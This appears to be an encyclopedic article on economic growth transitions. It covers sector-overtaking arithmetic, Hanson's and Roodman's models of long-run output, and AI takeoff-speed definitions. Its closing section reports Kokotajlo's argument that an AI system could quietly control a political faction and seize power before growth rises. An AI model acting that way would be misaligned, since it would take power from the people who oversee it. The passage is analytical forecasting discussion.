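# Growth transitions as a faster-growing new sector overtaking an old economy

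## What it means for a new sector to overtake an old economy

A growth transition is a lasting rise in the growth rate of an economy's total output. The usual examples are the spread of farming, from about ten thousand years ago, and the rise of mechanised industry in the last two or three centuries. Some economists explain these accelerations as structural change, in which a small sector grows much faster than the rest of the economy and keeps up that pace until it is so large that its growth rate is approximately that of the whole economy.

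Imagine a farming country with a few cotton mills. Farming and other handwork make up 99% of output and grow by 0.5% a year, while the mills make up the other 1% and grow by 8% a year. The country then grows by 0.575% a year, compared with 0.5% if it had no mills, and one bad harvest would hide the difference. But if both sectors keep growing at the same rates, the mills' share of output keeps rising, and national growth climbs from near 0.5% to near 8% even though neither sector has sped up.

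Britain in the late eighteenth century partly fits this picture. Richard Arkwright patented his water-frame, a water-powered spinning machine, in 1769. Competitors began to imitate it, and after the patent lapsed in the early 1780s they expanded output so quickly that yarn prices fell steeply, as Harley traced from company accounts in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution*. Harley nonetheless judges that cotton was too small and too weakly linked to other trades to have raised national growth as much as older histories supposed. The industry employed 425,000 people in the 1830s and produced 8% of British gross domestic product (GDP), according to Allen (2014), in *Cotton*. British GDP grew by less than 2% a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century, according to Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*.

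The picture is misleading about farming. Crafts estimates that agriculture employed not much more than a third of the British labour force in the middle of the eighteenth century. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, cites estimates that farming's share of male workers in England fell from about two-thirds around 1600 to about 40% by 1750, before Arkwright's first patent. He attributes this earlier shift mainly to demand, together with more productive farming. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller fraction of their income on food and a larger one on manufactures. The mills therefore grew up in an economy of weavers, smiths and servants as well as farmers. A sector's share can rise a long way without unusually fast technological progress, so a rising share alone is weak evidence for the sector model.

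### The basic terms

A growth mode is a long period in which total output grows at a roughly constant rate and one dominant way of producing sets that rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted such modes to estimates of world output and called the human ones hunting, farming and industry. A sector is a group of producers that economists count together, here because they share a way of producing. The new sector is the small, faster-growing part of an economy, and the old economy is everything else in it. Anything that grows at a constant rate has a constant doubling time, which is 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate. At 8% a year, the imaginary mills double their output in just under nine years, while the farms, at 0.5%, take about 139 years.

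The price of cloth already includes the price of yarn, which includes the price of raw cotton, so adding up all three would overstate an economy's output. Economists instead add up value added, which is what producers get for their goods minus what they paid other producers for materials and supplies. In Harley's price series for a standard piece of printing calico, the raw cotton for one piece cost 11.4 shillings in 1782–85, the yarn 42.9 and the woven cloth 49.0, after correction for the cost of living. Spinning thus added 31.5 shillings and weaving 6.1, though both figures are slightly too high because spinners and weavers also had other supplies to buy.

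Nominal output is valued at the prices of the current year, while real output is valued at fixed prices, so that only quantities can change it. In a fast-growing sector, real output can rise many times over while nominal output barely changes. By 1826–30 the gap between the price of yarn and the price of raw cotton, for that same piece of calico, had shrunk from 31.5 shillings to 2.5. A spinner who turned out twelve times as much yarn as in the early 1780s was adding slightly less value than before. The business's real output had grown twelvefold, but its value added had not grown at all relative to the cost of living.

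A sector's value share is its value added at current prices as a fraction of total output, so it depends on the price of yarn as well as the quantity. The sector's growth contribution is its share multiplied by its growth rate. For the imaginary mills, that is 1% of output times 8% growth, or 0.08 percentage points. Real output is also hard to measure because a good that nobody could buy earlier has no earlier price. The economist Phil Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, goes as far as to say that "real GDP is not a quantity". Growth figures for a sector full of new products therefore deserve some suspicion.

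The crossover date is when the new sector's share of output passes one half. The coexistence period is the time that share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. If Allen's 8% is any guide, cotton never came close to a crossover, so whatever overtook the old economy in Britain was much broader than cotton.

The last term, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people replace one good with another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities bought, divided by the percentage change in the ratio of the prices. If margarine becomes 10% cheaper relative to butter and households respond by buying 20% more of it relative to butter, the elasticity is 2. Economists call goods with an elasticity above 1 substitutes, and when one of a pair of substitutes gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on it. They call goods with an elasticity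 below 1, such as cars and petrol, complements. If petrol halves in price, people drive somewhat more but don't use twice as much petrol per car, so petrol takes a smaller share of what they spend on motoring. The same measure applies to inputs, such as machines and workers, and to whole sectors.

### Four premises

The claim that a fast new sector will come to set the pace of an economy rests on four premises:

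1. The new sector exists early, at small scale, before total growth changes.
2. It keeps its growth rate as it grows.
3. Its share of the value of output rises.
4. It can get the inputs it needs.

If all of them hold, the conclusion is little more than arithmetic, since total growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares. But any one can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

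Early existence seems the safest of the four, but some models cast doubt on it. Hanson expects that a new mode "might be found in small quantities substantially before" it noticeably affects total growth, and he points to farming populations that seem to have grown for several millennia before farming dominated. He also mentions models in which a faster way of producing is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If those models are right, the new sector does not spend long at small scale, or at least cannot appear until the economy reaches that threshold.

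The premise that the sector keeps its growth rate is much more demanding. Parts of an economy often grow far faster than the whole, but Hanson observes that such processes "almost always slow down" as the size of the total economy comes to limit them. In an online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay on whether past growth gives reason to expect a future explosion, one reader argued that most industries grow fast at first, then level off and often decline. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that productivity in semiconductors, batteries and farming has risen fairly steadily for decades, and that adoption is more likely to level off because it has a ceiling. Both could be right, since a sector's productivity may keep improving for decades after it runs out of new customers, while its output growth slows.

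Whether the new sector's value share rises depends on how fast its output grows compared with how fast its prices fall, as the calico figures show. If its goods are good substitutes for what the old economy makes, falling prices shift spending towards the new sector and its share rises. If they are complements, the sector can grow very fast in real terms while its share of spending shrinks.

A new sector depends on the old economy for inputs. Cheap yarn still had to be woven into cloth, and in the 1780s and 1790s weavers worked by hand. In Harley's figures, the margin between the price of cloth and the price of yarn, which went largely to the weavers and their employers, rose from 6.1 shillings a piece in 1782–85 to 10.9 in 1796–1800, and weavers' wages rose dramatically. The margin and the wages began to fall only after the turn of the century, when workers from traditional trades had crowded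 into weaving. The mills could expand because the old economy had people to spare, a condition on which W. Arthur Lewis later based a well-known model of development. A new sector whose needs the old economy could not easily meet would have to slow down or pay much more.

### Two other accounts of faster growth

In one rival account, the whole economy grows faster as it gets bigger, without a separate new sector, because more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. Michael Kremer set out the classic version in 1993, and David Roodman later reworked it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving.

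On another view, a new technology raises productivity throughout the economy without forming a separate sector that overtakes the old one. Steam power is an example. Mills, railways and ships all came to use it, and by Crafts's account its effect on British productivity peaked only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent.

The historical evidence does not settle which account is right, largely because the early data are so poor. Garfinkel reports that Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds very little support for a long, smooth acceleration, and considers a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence. Christiano objects that the idea of distinct jumps rests on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel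 rejects elsewhere, and that a model with several separate growth rates should fit better because it has more free parameters. But he accepts that farming could have produced a real jump, as farmed food became large relative to foraged food. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, calls episodic acceleration "quite plausible", though he has seen no simple set of equations that generates it. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, allows that better data might show smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct jumps in others.

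For AI, the evidence to look for depends on which of these accounts is right. On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), the researcher Tamay Besiroglu called it an open question whether explosive growth from AI would be a new growth mode or a continuation of the old acceleration. If the whole economy accelerates together, there is no small, fast-growing sector to find beforehand, and the evidence has to come from total output. If AI works as steam did, the evidence is higher productivity in many industries, which may come late or hardly at all. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on computing: the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth has not risen above its historical average of about 2% a year.

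Only the sector account implies that the next growth mode could be observed early, at small scale, while national growth still looks ordinary. Someone looking for the industrial mode in 1750 might have noticed scientific journals. Hanson reports that their number has doubled about every 15 years since then. World output at the time took around a century to double. He rightly treats the match with later economic growth as weak evidence, because it is easy to pick out the right series two and a half centuries later. In 1750, journals would have been one of several fast-growing things, most of which presumably came to nothing.

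A small, fast-growing AI sector today would likewise fit both the sector account and the start of an ordinary boom. Christiano thinks it reasonably plausible that an automated part of the economy could outgrow the rest until it drives total growth, but he expects its complementarity with the rest of the economy to make the change less abrupt than the growth rates alone suggest. AI's contribution is also hard to measure because AI could be both a sector and a general improvement. Statisticians can count the firms that sell computing power and AI models as a sector, but much of the gain to a hospital or a bank that uses the models would appear, if at all, in the output of hospitals and banks.

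## Economic history fitted as an old and a new economy added together

Hanson's paper on exponential modes expresses the sector account in equations. It models two million years of world output as the combined output of a few economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Holden Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, calls it the main attempt he knows of to explore whether an even faster growth mode could follow the present one.

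The results changed from version to version. Hanson (1998) announced the first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, estimating that the economy would double every one month to four years in the next mode. By May 2000 the estimate was about two weeks. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson gave a doubling time in days but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. The fitted values below are from the May 2000 version.

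### The world output series

Nobody recorded world output before modern times. Hanson took most of his 54 data points from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population estimates. De Long measured how income per person and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, then used this relation to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that this works, because the relation comes from a period when people were escaping the near-subsistence conditions of earlier periods. For most of history, the series is in effect a poor-quality population series. Roodman weights his own observations by published error ranges of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

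The data for the hunting period are even weaker. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population figures, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman noticed that the second figure does not match the inputs used to calculate it. Its author, Kenneth Weiss, assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which makes 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss was quick to assume that his paper contained an error, but it is unclear which number is wrong. If the total is wrong and the inputs are right, more people were alive in 750,000 BC than the four million or so of 10,000 BC, and the steady growth of the hunting mode disappears. The older figures that Hanson had discarded as speculation give a similar growth rate, so the fitted rate may not be far off, but it is more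 doubtful that growth was constant.

### From a sum to a CES function

Hanson's first model treats world output as the sum of growth modes, each growing at a constant rate for ever. A slow mode can be the largest for hundreds of thousands of years if it starts large enough, until a faster one outgrows it. The old and new economies have no effect on each other. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

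A sum of three terms, for hunting, farming and industry, fitted visibly badly. Four terms fitted well, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve of continuous acceleration, which reached infinity in 2004. The extra term doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could not connect it with any particular way of producing. He thinks it is there only because the industrial transition was slower than a plain sum allows. That seems right, because an industrial sector that doubled every 15 years would take just under a century to grow from 10% to 90% of an economy made up only of industry and farming.

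To let transitions run faster or slower, he replaced the sum with a CES function, a formula that combines two quantities with a constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a determines how abruptly growth passes from one to the other. With a = 1, the formula is the plain sum. As a rises, C gets closer to the larger of the two, and growth switches more suddenly. As a falls towards zero, the transition takes longer. (Hanson writes that the two growth rates add up in that limit, but the formula gives their average.) Hanson first combined hunting with farming, then the result with industry.

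| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from | CES power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The CES version omits the 58-year mode. It has the same number of adjustable parameters as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller, which Hanson calls a modest improvement.

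### How long the transitions last

The length of each transition follows from the fitted values. Write w for y^a / (x^a + y^a). The growth rate of C is then w times the new mode's rate plus (1 − w) times the old one's, so w is the weight of the new mode in total growth. The odds w/(1 − w) equal (y/x)^a, and their logarithm rises each year by a(g_new − g_old), where the g's are continuous growth rates. Going from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, whose natural logarithm is 4.39. Therefore:

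years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (a(g_new − g_old))

In this fit, farming grew by 0.076% a year and hunting by almost nothing, so with a = 2.4 the transition from hunting to farming took about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 to 3650 BC. Industry grows by 11% a year, but with a = 0.094 its transition takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. Measured in the new sector's doubling times, the farming transition was far more abrupt, taking fewer than three compared with 68 for industry.

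Hanson concludes that farming substituted for hunting and that industry complements farming. He puts the boundary between substitutes and complements at a = 1, because above it the two modes together produce less than their sum, and below it more. This makes some sense for hunting and farming, since they competed for land and labour. But economists put the boundary at an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity in this formula is 1/(1 − a), so a = 0.094 gives about 1.1, which makes industry and the old economy mild substitutes. At an elasticity of exactly 1, neither side's weight would ever change, however fast one of them grew, so at a value just above 1 the faster-growing side takes over very slowly.

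The farming value, a = 2.4, gives an elasticity of about −0.7, which is outside the range of ordinary production functions. A producer who could buy both inputs at fixed prices would use only one of them. The number is best read as a description of a sudden switch, not as a measurement of how well grain replaced game.

The variables x and y also can't be the outputs of two sectors unless a = 1, which makes the formula a plain sum. At the crossover, where x equals y, the formula makes the total 2^(1/a) times either one. That is 2 when a = 1, as it should be for two sectors of equal size, but about 1,600 when a = 0.094.

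### Reading the modes as sectors

Hanson nonetheless interprets the growth modes as an old sector and a new one. He says that most fast-growing processes slow down as they get larger, but very rarely one changes the economy so thoroughly that the process keeps its growth rate and the whole economy speeds up to match. The equations assume this rare case but don't explain why it happens.

In these fits, new sectors also exist far too early. As Roodman points out, the model implies that every later revolution was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only from different starting sizes. His figures put world output in 2019 at about 184 billion times a subsistence income of $400 a year. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years to reach that size would have equaled one person's subsistence in about 1460, and before that it would have been too small to count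 as a sector. The new sector must therefore have started at some point, but the fit does not show when or why. One possible explanation is the minimum scale that Hanson mentions, and another is that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new growth mode.

The fit puts the crossover to industry in 2020. In March 2000, when the estimated date was 2019, a reader, Hal Finney, asked whether farming could still be larger than industry. Hanson (2000), in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, promised to look into it. He also explained that growth in the middle of a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so a doubling time of 15 years over the last half-century was consistent with an eventual 6.3 years.

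By May he had accepted that the modes could not literally be farming and industry, and that much of the non-farming economy had to belong to the old mode. He tentatively proposed that the new mode was science, broadly understood as knowledge that spreads through networks of specialists, whereas the old mode had spread seeds and artefacts from place to place. This interpretation preserves the fit, but if nobody could say in 2000 which activities belonged to a sector that was about to make up half the economy, the model is not much help in spotting the next such sector while it is small.

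Growth since 2000 gives a better test. The CES values imply that growth in world output should have sped up, with the doubling time falling from about 17 years in 1970 to 12.5 in 2020. Output should have grown by about 5.3% a year between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's series it doubled over those 19 years, which is 3.6% a year. De Long's series adds about 0.7 percentage points a year for better and more varied goods, which closes less than half of the gap. Hanson kept to the forecast in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, writing that the transition "is not over yet" and that a doubling time of about six years lay ahead. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

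Hanson himself had tested both models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. The four-term sum, which includes the unexplained term, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the crossover in 2060. He was reassured that its industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. But agreement between two fits is weak support for a growth rate that the world economy has not yet reached.

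### The forecast of a next mode

The forecast depends on the next change resembling the earlier ones. If the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, counts as the first mode, then each later mode in the CES fit doubled about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

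Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise", but it is far more precise than the evidence supports. It rests on only three ratios, of which one compares brains with economies and two use the doubtful hunting figures. It also starts from a six-year doubling time that the economy has not reached. The same method applied to the four-term sum gives anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

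The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. To show what a transition might look like, Hanson worked through one that becomes noticeable in 2041. The growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value that year, after rising by less than 0.4% the year before. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. National statistics would show very little sign of such a change beforehand.

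He later looked for archaeological support in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed 5,000 years ago, and he cites finds that make supposed revolutions look gradual, such as a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. But the May 2000 fit doesn't predict this acceleration, because its growth rate doesn't reach twice the hunting level until about 7900 BC. One would also expect gradual change in the archaeological record if growth had accelerated continuously, with no separate modes.

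### Continuous acceleration with random shocks

Roodman's model puts into an equation the rival account in which the whole economy speeds up as it gets bigger, without a new sector. The growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y, roughly as follows:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

δ stands mostly for depreciation, and s for the share of output that people reinvest and how productive that reinvestment is. Growth is steady if B is zero, while a bigger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that every doubling of world output raises the reinvestment term by nearly half. The shocks have lasting effects, so an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years also delays everything that would have followed from it.

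Roodman's model fits data from 10,000 BC onwards well. When it predicts each observation from the one before, most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. The model also implies that output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable, upwards or downwards, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, rather than as a literal forecast.

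But the model's errors follow a pattern. Growth exceeded its predictions by increasing amounts in the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen increasingly short of them since 1960. A new growth mode would produce roughly this pattern, because growth would jump and then stay at a steady rate, and an accelerating model predicts neither. The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047.

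A defender of continuous acceleration can answer that long runs of fast or slow growth need not be modes. Institutions can be good or bad for a century at a time, and technology may have easy and hard stretches, so one period's luck carries over into the next. Anyone who fits several exponentials to such a bumpy history will find modes in it, especially with eight parameters, where Roodman uses four. Roodman does not think the recent slowdown settles the matter either. In a report for Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he allows that this time could be different.

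Industry reached different countries at different times, so world totals blur what may have been sharp national changes. This is a fair defence of separate modes for the world series, but a weaker one for Britain, which industrialised first and whose own growth picked up only slowly.

The two sides are also more alike than they sound, because the industrial transition in Hanson's CES fit lasts from about 1800 to 2230. His curve therefore accelerates through the whole modern period, much as Roodman's does, and both overshot the growth of recent decades. The four-term sum, in which growth levels off in the twentieth century, came closer to recent growth, but only by including a mode that nobody can explain.

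### Productivity that grows in straight lines

A third description keeps the breaks but replaces exponential growth with linear growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, whereas most growth models assume a roughly constant percentage. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1.25% forty years later, when the level had doubled. On this view, people should have expected the productivity slowdown.

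To compare the two assumptions, they let the trend drift in both models and scored each on its forecasts of American TFP ten years ahead. They began with a weight of 10% on the additive model. The weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then rose almost to 100%. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined.

The size of the step sometimes changes. In the United States it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, with a break around 1930 that neither model could predict. Over a longer span, the paper describes productivity at the frontier as growing in a straight line within each of three periods, 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930, and 1930 to today. Those breaks do not match the dates in Hanson's four-term sum, 1730 and 1903.

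This counts against the premise that a new sector keeps its growth rate, at least if that rate depends on productivity. After each break, the percentage growth rate of productivity would fall until the next break. This does not directly refute Hanson's model, because total output also depends on population and capital. Even with linear TFP, output per hour rises by growing amounts as capital accumulates. But for total output to keep growing at a constant rate, something other than TFP would have to make a lasting contribution. Population growth is unlikely to do so in the United States, where Roodman reports that it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

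### What a series of totals can decide

Roodman's statistical test decisively rejects a single constant growth rate for all of history. The period since 1960 is also evidence against any model in which world growth should already have been speeding up.

Finer distinctions need far better data than exist for most of the past. Jones and colleagues had annual figures for a single well-documented country, but they could not determine from the evidence up to 1960 whether its productivity grew linearly or exponentially, because the break around 1930 obscured the difference. For the rise of farming there is at best about one guess per millennium, and each could be wrong by a factor of two, so the modeller largely chooses the shape of that transition.

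Better data on total output would not be enough to show that a faster-growing sector overtook an old economy, because a smooth rise in total growth can often be written as a slow part plus a fast part, whether or not the fast part matches a real sector. The 58-year mode, for example, improves the fit but corresponds to no known group of producers. Testing whether a small sector grew faster and took over requires records over time of what it produced, how many people lived from it and what share of spending it received.

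## When a fast-doubling sector becomes visible in total growth

A small, fast-growing sector, like the imaginary cotton mills, barely changes total output at first. If both growth rates stay constant, and the new sector's goods keep their price relative to everything else, simple arithmetic gives the date when the sector becomes visible in total growth. The price assumption is strong, and it failed for cotton yarn.

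### The share formulas

Write N for the output of the new sector, which grows at the continuous rate g_new, and O for the output of the old economy, which grows at g_old. The new sector's share is s = N/(N + O), so the odds s/(1 − s) are simply N/O, and they grow at the difference between the two rates. If the share starts at s₀, then after t years:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^((g_new − g_old)t)

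Total growth is again the share-weighted average:

total growth = s·g_new + (1 − s)·g_old

The first term, s·g_new, is the new sector's contribution to total growth. A contribution of one percentage point raises total growth by slightly less than a point, because the old economy has a smaller weight in the average.

Setting the odds to 1 gives the time to the crossover, and the coexistence period follows from the earlier formula for Hanson's transitions, with a = 1:

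years to crossover = ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) / (g_new − g_old)

coexistence period = 4.39 / (g_new − g_old)

Take a sector that starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, in an old economy that grows by 3%. Its continuous growth rate is 69.3%, so it adds one percentage point when its share reaches 1/69.3, or 1.44%. The odds must rise 14.6-fold to get there. The logarithm of 14.6 is 2.68, and the odds grow by 66.3% a year, so this takes 4.0 years. The same calculation gives the other rows:

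| New sector doubles every | Share when it adds one point | Years until it adds one point | Years to crossover | Years between the two | Coexistence period, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7% | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 4.0 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 2.9% | 10.7 | 21.8 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 5 years | 7.2% | 40.1 | 63.6 | 23.5 | 40.5 |

The faster a sector grows, the smaller it is when it first makes a difference to total growth. A sector that doubles every six months adds a percentage point to total growth when it is less than a hundredth of the economy, and many people will not yet have bought anything from it. Faster growth also leaves much less time to react. A sector that doubles every five years takes more than two decades to go from adding one point to making up half the economy, while one that doubles every six months takes less than four years.

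Total growth speeds up at the rate s(1 − s)(g_new − g_old)², which is tiny while s is small and greatest at the crossover. At the crossover, the sector that doubles every year raises the economy's growth rate by 11 percentage points a year, while the one that doubles every five years raises it by only 0.3.

A sector cannot push total growth above its own growth rate. Growth of more than 30% a year, which Coefficient Giving calls explosive, therefore requires a sector that doubles in less than about 2.6 years. One objection to explosive growth is that no part of the economy is growing nearly that fast. On the sector account, this objection carries some weight, because the fast sector should exist before total growth speeds up. The objection is weaker for very fast sectors. If a sector doubles every year and makes up 0.1% of output today, it made up 0.001% about seven years ago, when few people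 would have looked for it.

### Three meanings of "visible"

A fast-doubling sector can become visible in sector data, in total growth or in the growth trend. It appears in sector data as soon as statisticians give it its own category, which they could do at 0.1% of output, when a sector that doubles yearly adds 0.07 percentage points to growth. Detecting it in total growth is harder, because its contribution must exceed the size of later revisions to the figures. To change the trend, it must keep growth outside the usual range for longer than one good year could explain.

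Suppose that statisticians often revise a year's growth by half a percentage point. The sector that doubles every year contributes more than that to total growth after three years, and the one that doubles every five years does so after 33. Suppose also that a change of trend means total growth of 6% instead of 3%. The yearly-doubling sector brings total growth to 6% after 5.8 years, when it is 4.5% of the economy. The slower sector takes 55 years, and by then it is 28% of the economy.

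But a single year of 6% growth could be an ordinary boom, so a cautious observer might wait another three years. If the sector doubles every five years, the delay matters little, because growth will have risen only to about 6.8% and the crossover will still be six years off. If it doubles every year, growth will have reached about 20%, the sector will be a quarter of the economy, and the crossover will be less than two years away. Waiting three years is sensible for ordinary business cycles, but it would be far too slow for a sector that doubles every year.

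### An error in the starting share or in the growth rate

The starting share is always uncertain, if only because people disagree about what belongs to the sector, but this has a limited effect on the dates. If the true share is half the estimate, every date comes about one doubling time later. If it is a tenth of the estimate, the dates come three or four doubling times later. For a sector that doubles every year, a tenfold overestimate delays the crossover from 10.4 years to 13.9. For one that doubles every five years, it adds about 21 years, which is a long time but only about a third of the original wait.

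Slowing growth has a much larger effect. Suppose the sector starts out doubling every year, but its growth rate falls each year by 5% of its previous value. The crossover then comes after 15.4 years. If the growth rate falls by 10% a year instead, the crossover never comes, even though in its first year the sector looks almost exactly like one that will take over the economy. Its share peaks at about 18% after 30 years, and it never adds more than 1.5 percentage points to total growth.

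So an observer with limited resources should use them to find out whether the growth rate is holding up rather than to measure the sector's exact size. The growth rate is also harder to forecast, because a census can measure how large the sector is today but can't show whether it will still double every year when it is a hundred times larger.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Researchers who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether total output would give any warning of it. They use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to dominating it. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which a four-year period of doubling in world output ends before the first one-year period of doubling begins. He expected the same order at other speeds, with output doubling over eight years, for example, before it doubles over two.

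He argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will exist earlier and have almost as large an effect. Companies try to make every version as useful as they can, and cheap, sudden leaps become rare once an industry spends enormous sums on research. Deployment should also speed up gradually. Present systems take years to spread and very powerful ones would spread quickly, so the systems in between should spread at intermediate speeds.

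AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Both fall in the period when farming spread, which is also when the abrupt transition in Hanson's fit occurs. But the AI Impacts paper and Hanson's fit both draw largely on De Long's series, so their agreement adds little evidence.

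In a discussion of the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a long reply, evidently by Christiano, considers an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is the sum of AI output and human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI and people each produce one unit, because the total then grows from two units to four over the next year. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit, which by itself roughly doubled the total. Whether the definition is met therefore depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year.

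If the old economy grows by 3% a year, the dividing line moves to about 3.2, a doubling time of seven months. The sector in the table that doubles every six months therefore produces a fast takeoff. Total output grows by 5.5%, 12% and then 36% in the three years before its first one-year doubling. With the sector that doubles every year, total output completes a four-year doubling after about ten years and never quite doubles in a single year. But this case fails the test that an eight-year doubling must finish before a two-year doubling begins, because output grows by only 86% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling. So whether a takeoff counts as slow can depend on which pair of periods the test uses.

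The definition also gives little advance notice. By the time total output completes the four-year doubling that is supposed to come first, a sector that doubles every year already makes up 47% of the economy. If the sector triples each year instead, the four-year doubling ends only about two months before the one-year doubling begins. The post similarly argues that AI could develop gradually and still have no major effect on output until it is close to transforming the economy.

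Christiano accepts that this is a close call. He originally gave a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his definition, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the wider debate, gives his figure as about one in three. In the later reply he raises the chance to 40–50%, mostly from scenarios near the boundary. He still sees reasons to expect more gradual growth than the plain sum implies. AI and people will complement each other to some extent, and he thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AI's greater difficulty with long tasks is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, which grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Part of AI's recent growth also comes from rising investment, which gets harder to multiply once it is large.

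Takeoff could be faster if a much larger share of AI systems than of people work on AI research, as may happen. If half of them do, they could speed up progress when their combined output equals that of millions of people, long before it equals that of billions. Another participant in the discussion thinks AI and people complement each other too little to matter, but would expect a slow takeoff if that were wrong. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well AI replaces people, which a chart of total growth doesn't show.

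### Kokotajlo's objection

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different capabilities and happen after different delays, so he concludes that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

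He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to do many people's jobs, so it must be cheaper than those people. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Companies also need years to turn AI into growth, because they have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it adds little to measured output.

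How late a new sector shows up in total growth depends on what counts as faster growth. In comments on the copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* posted to the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo puts the threshold at 9% a year or more. By the share formulas, a sector that doubles every year brings total growth to 9% after about seven years, when it is less than a tenth of the economy. A sector that doubles every five years does so only after the crossover. For slower sectors, this threshold therefore makes his conclusion easier to reach, since AI could become half the economy before growth counted as noticeably faster.

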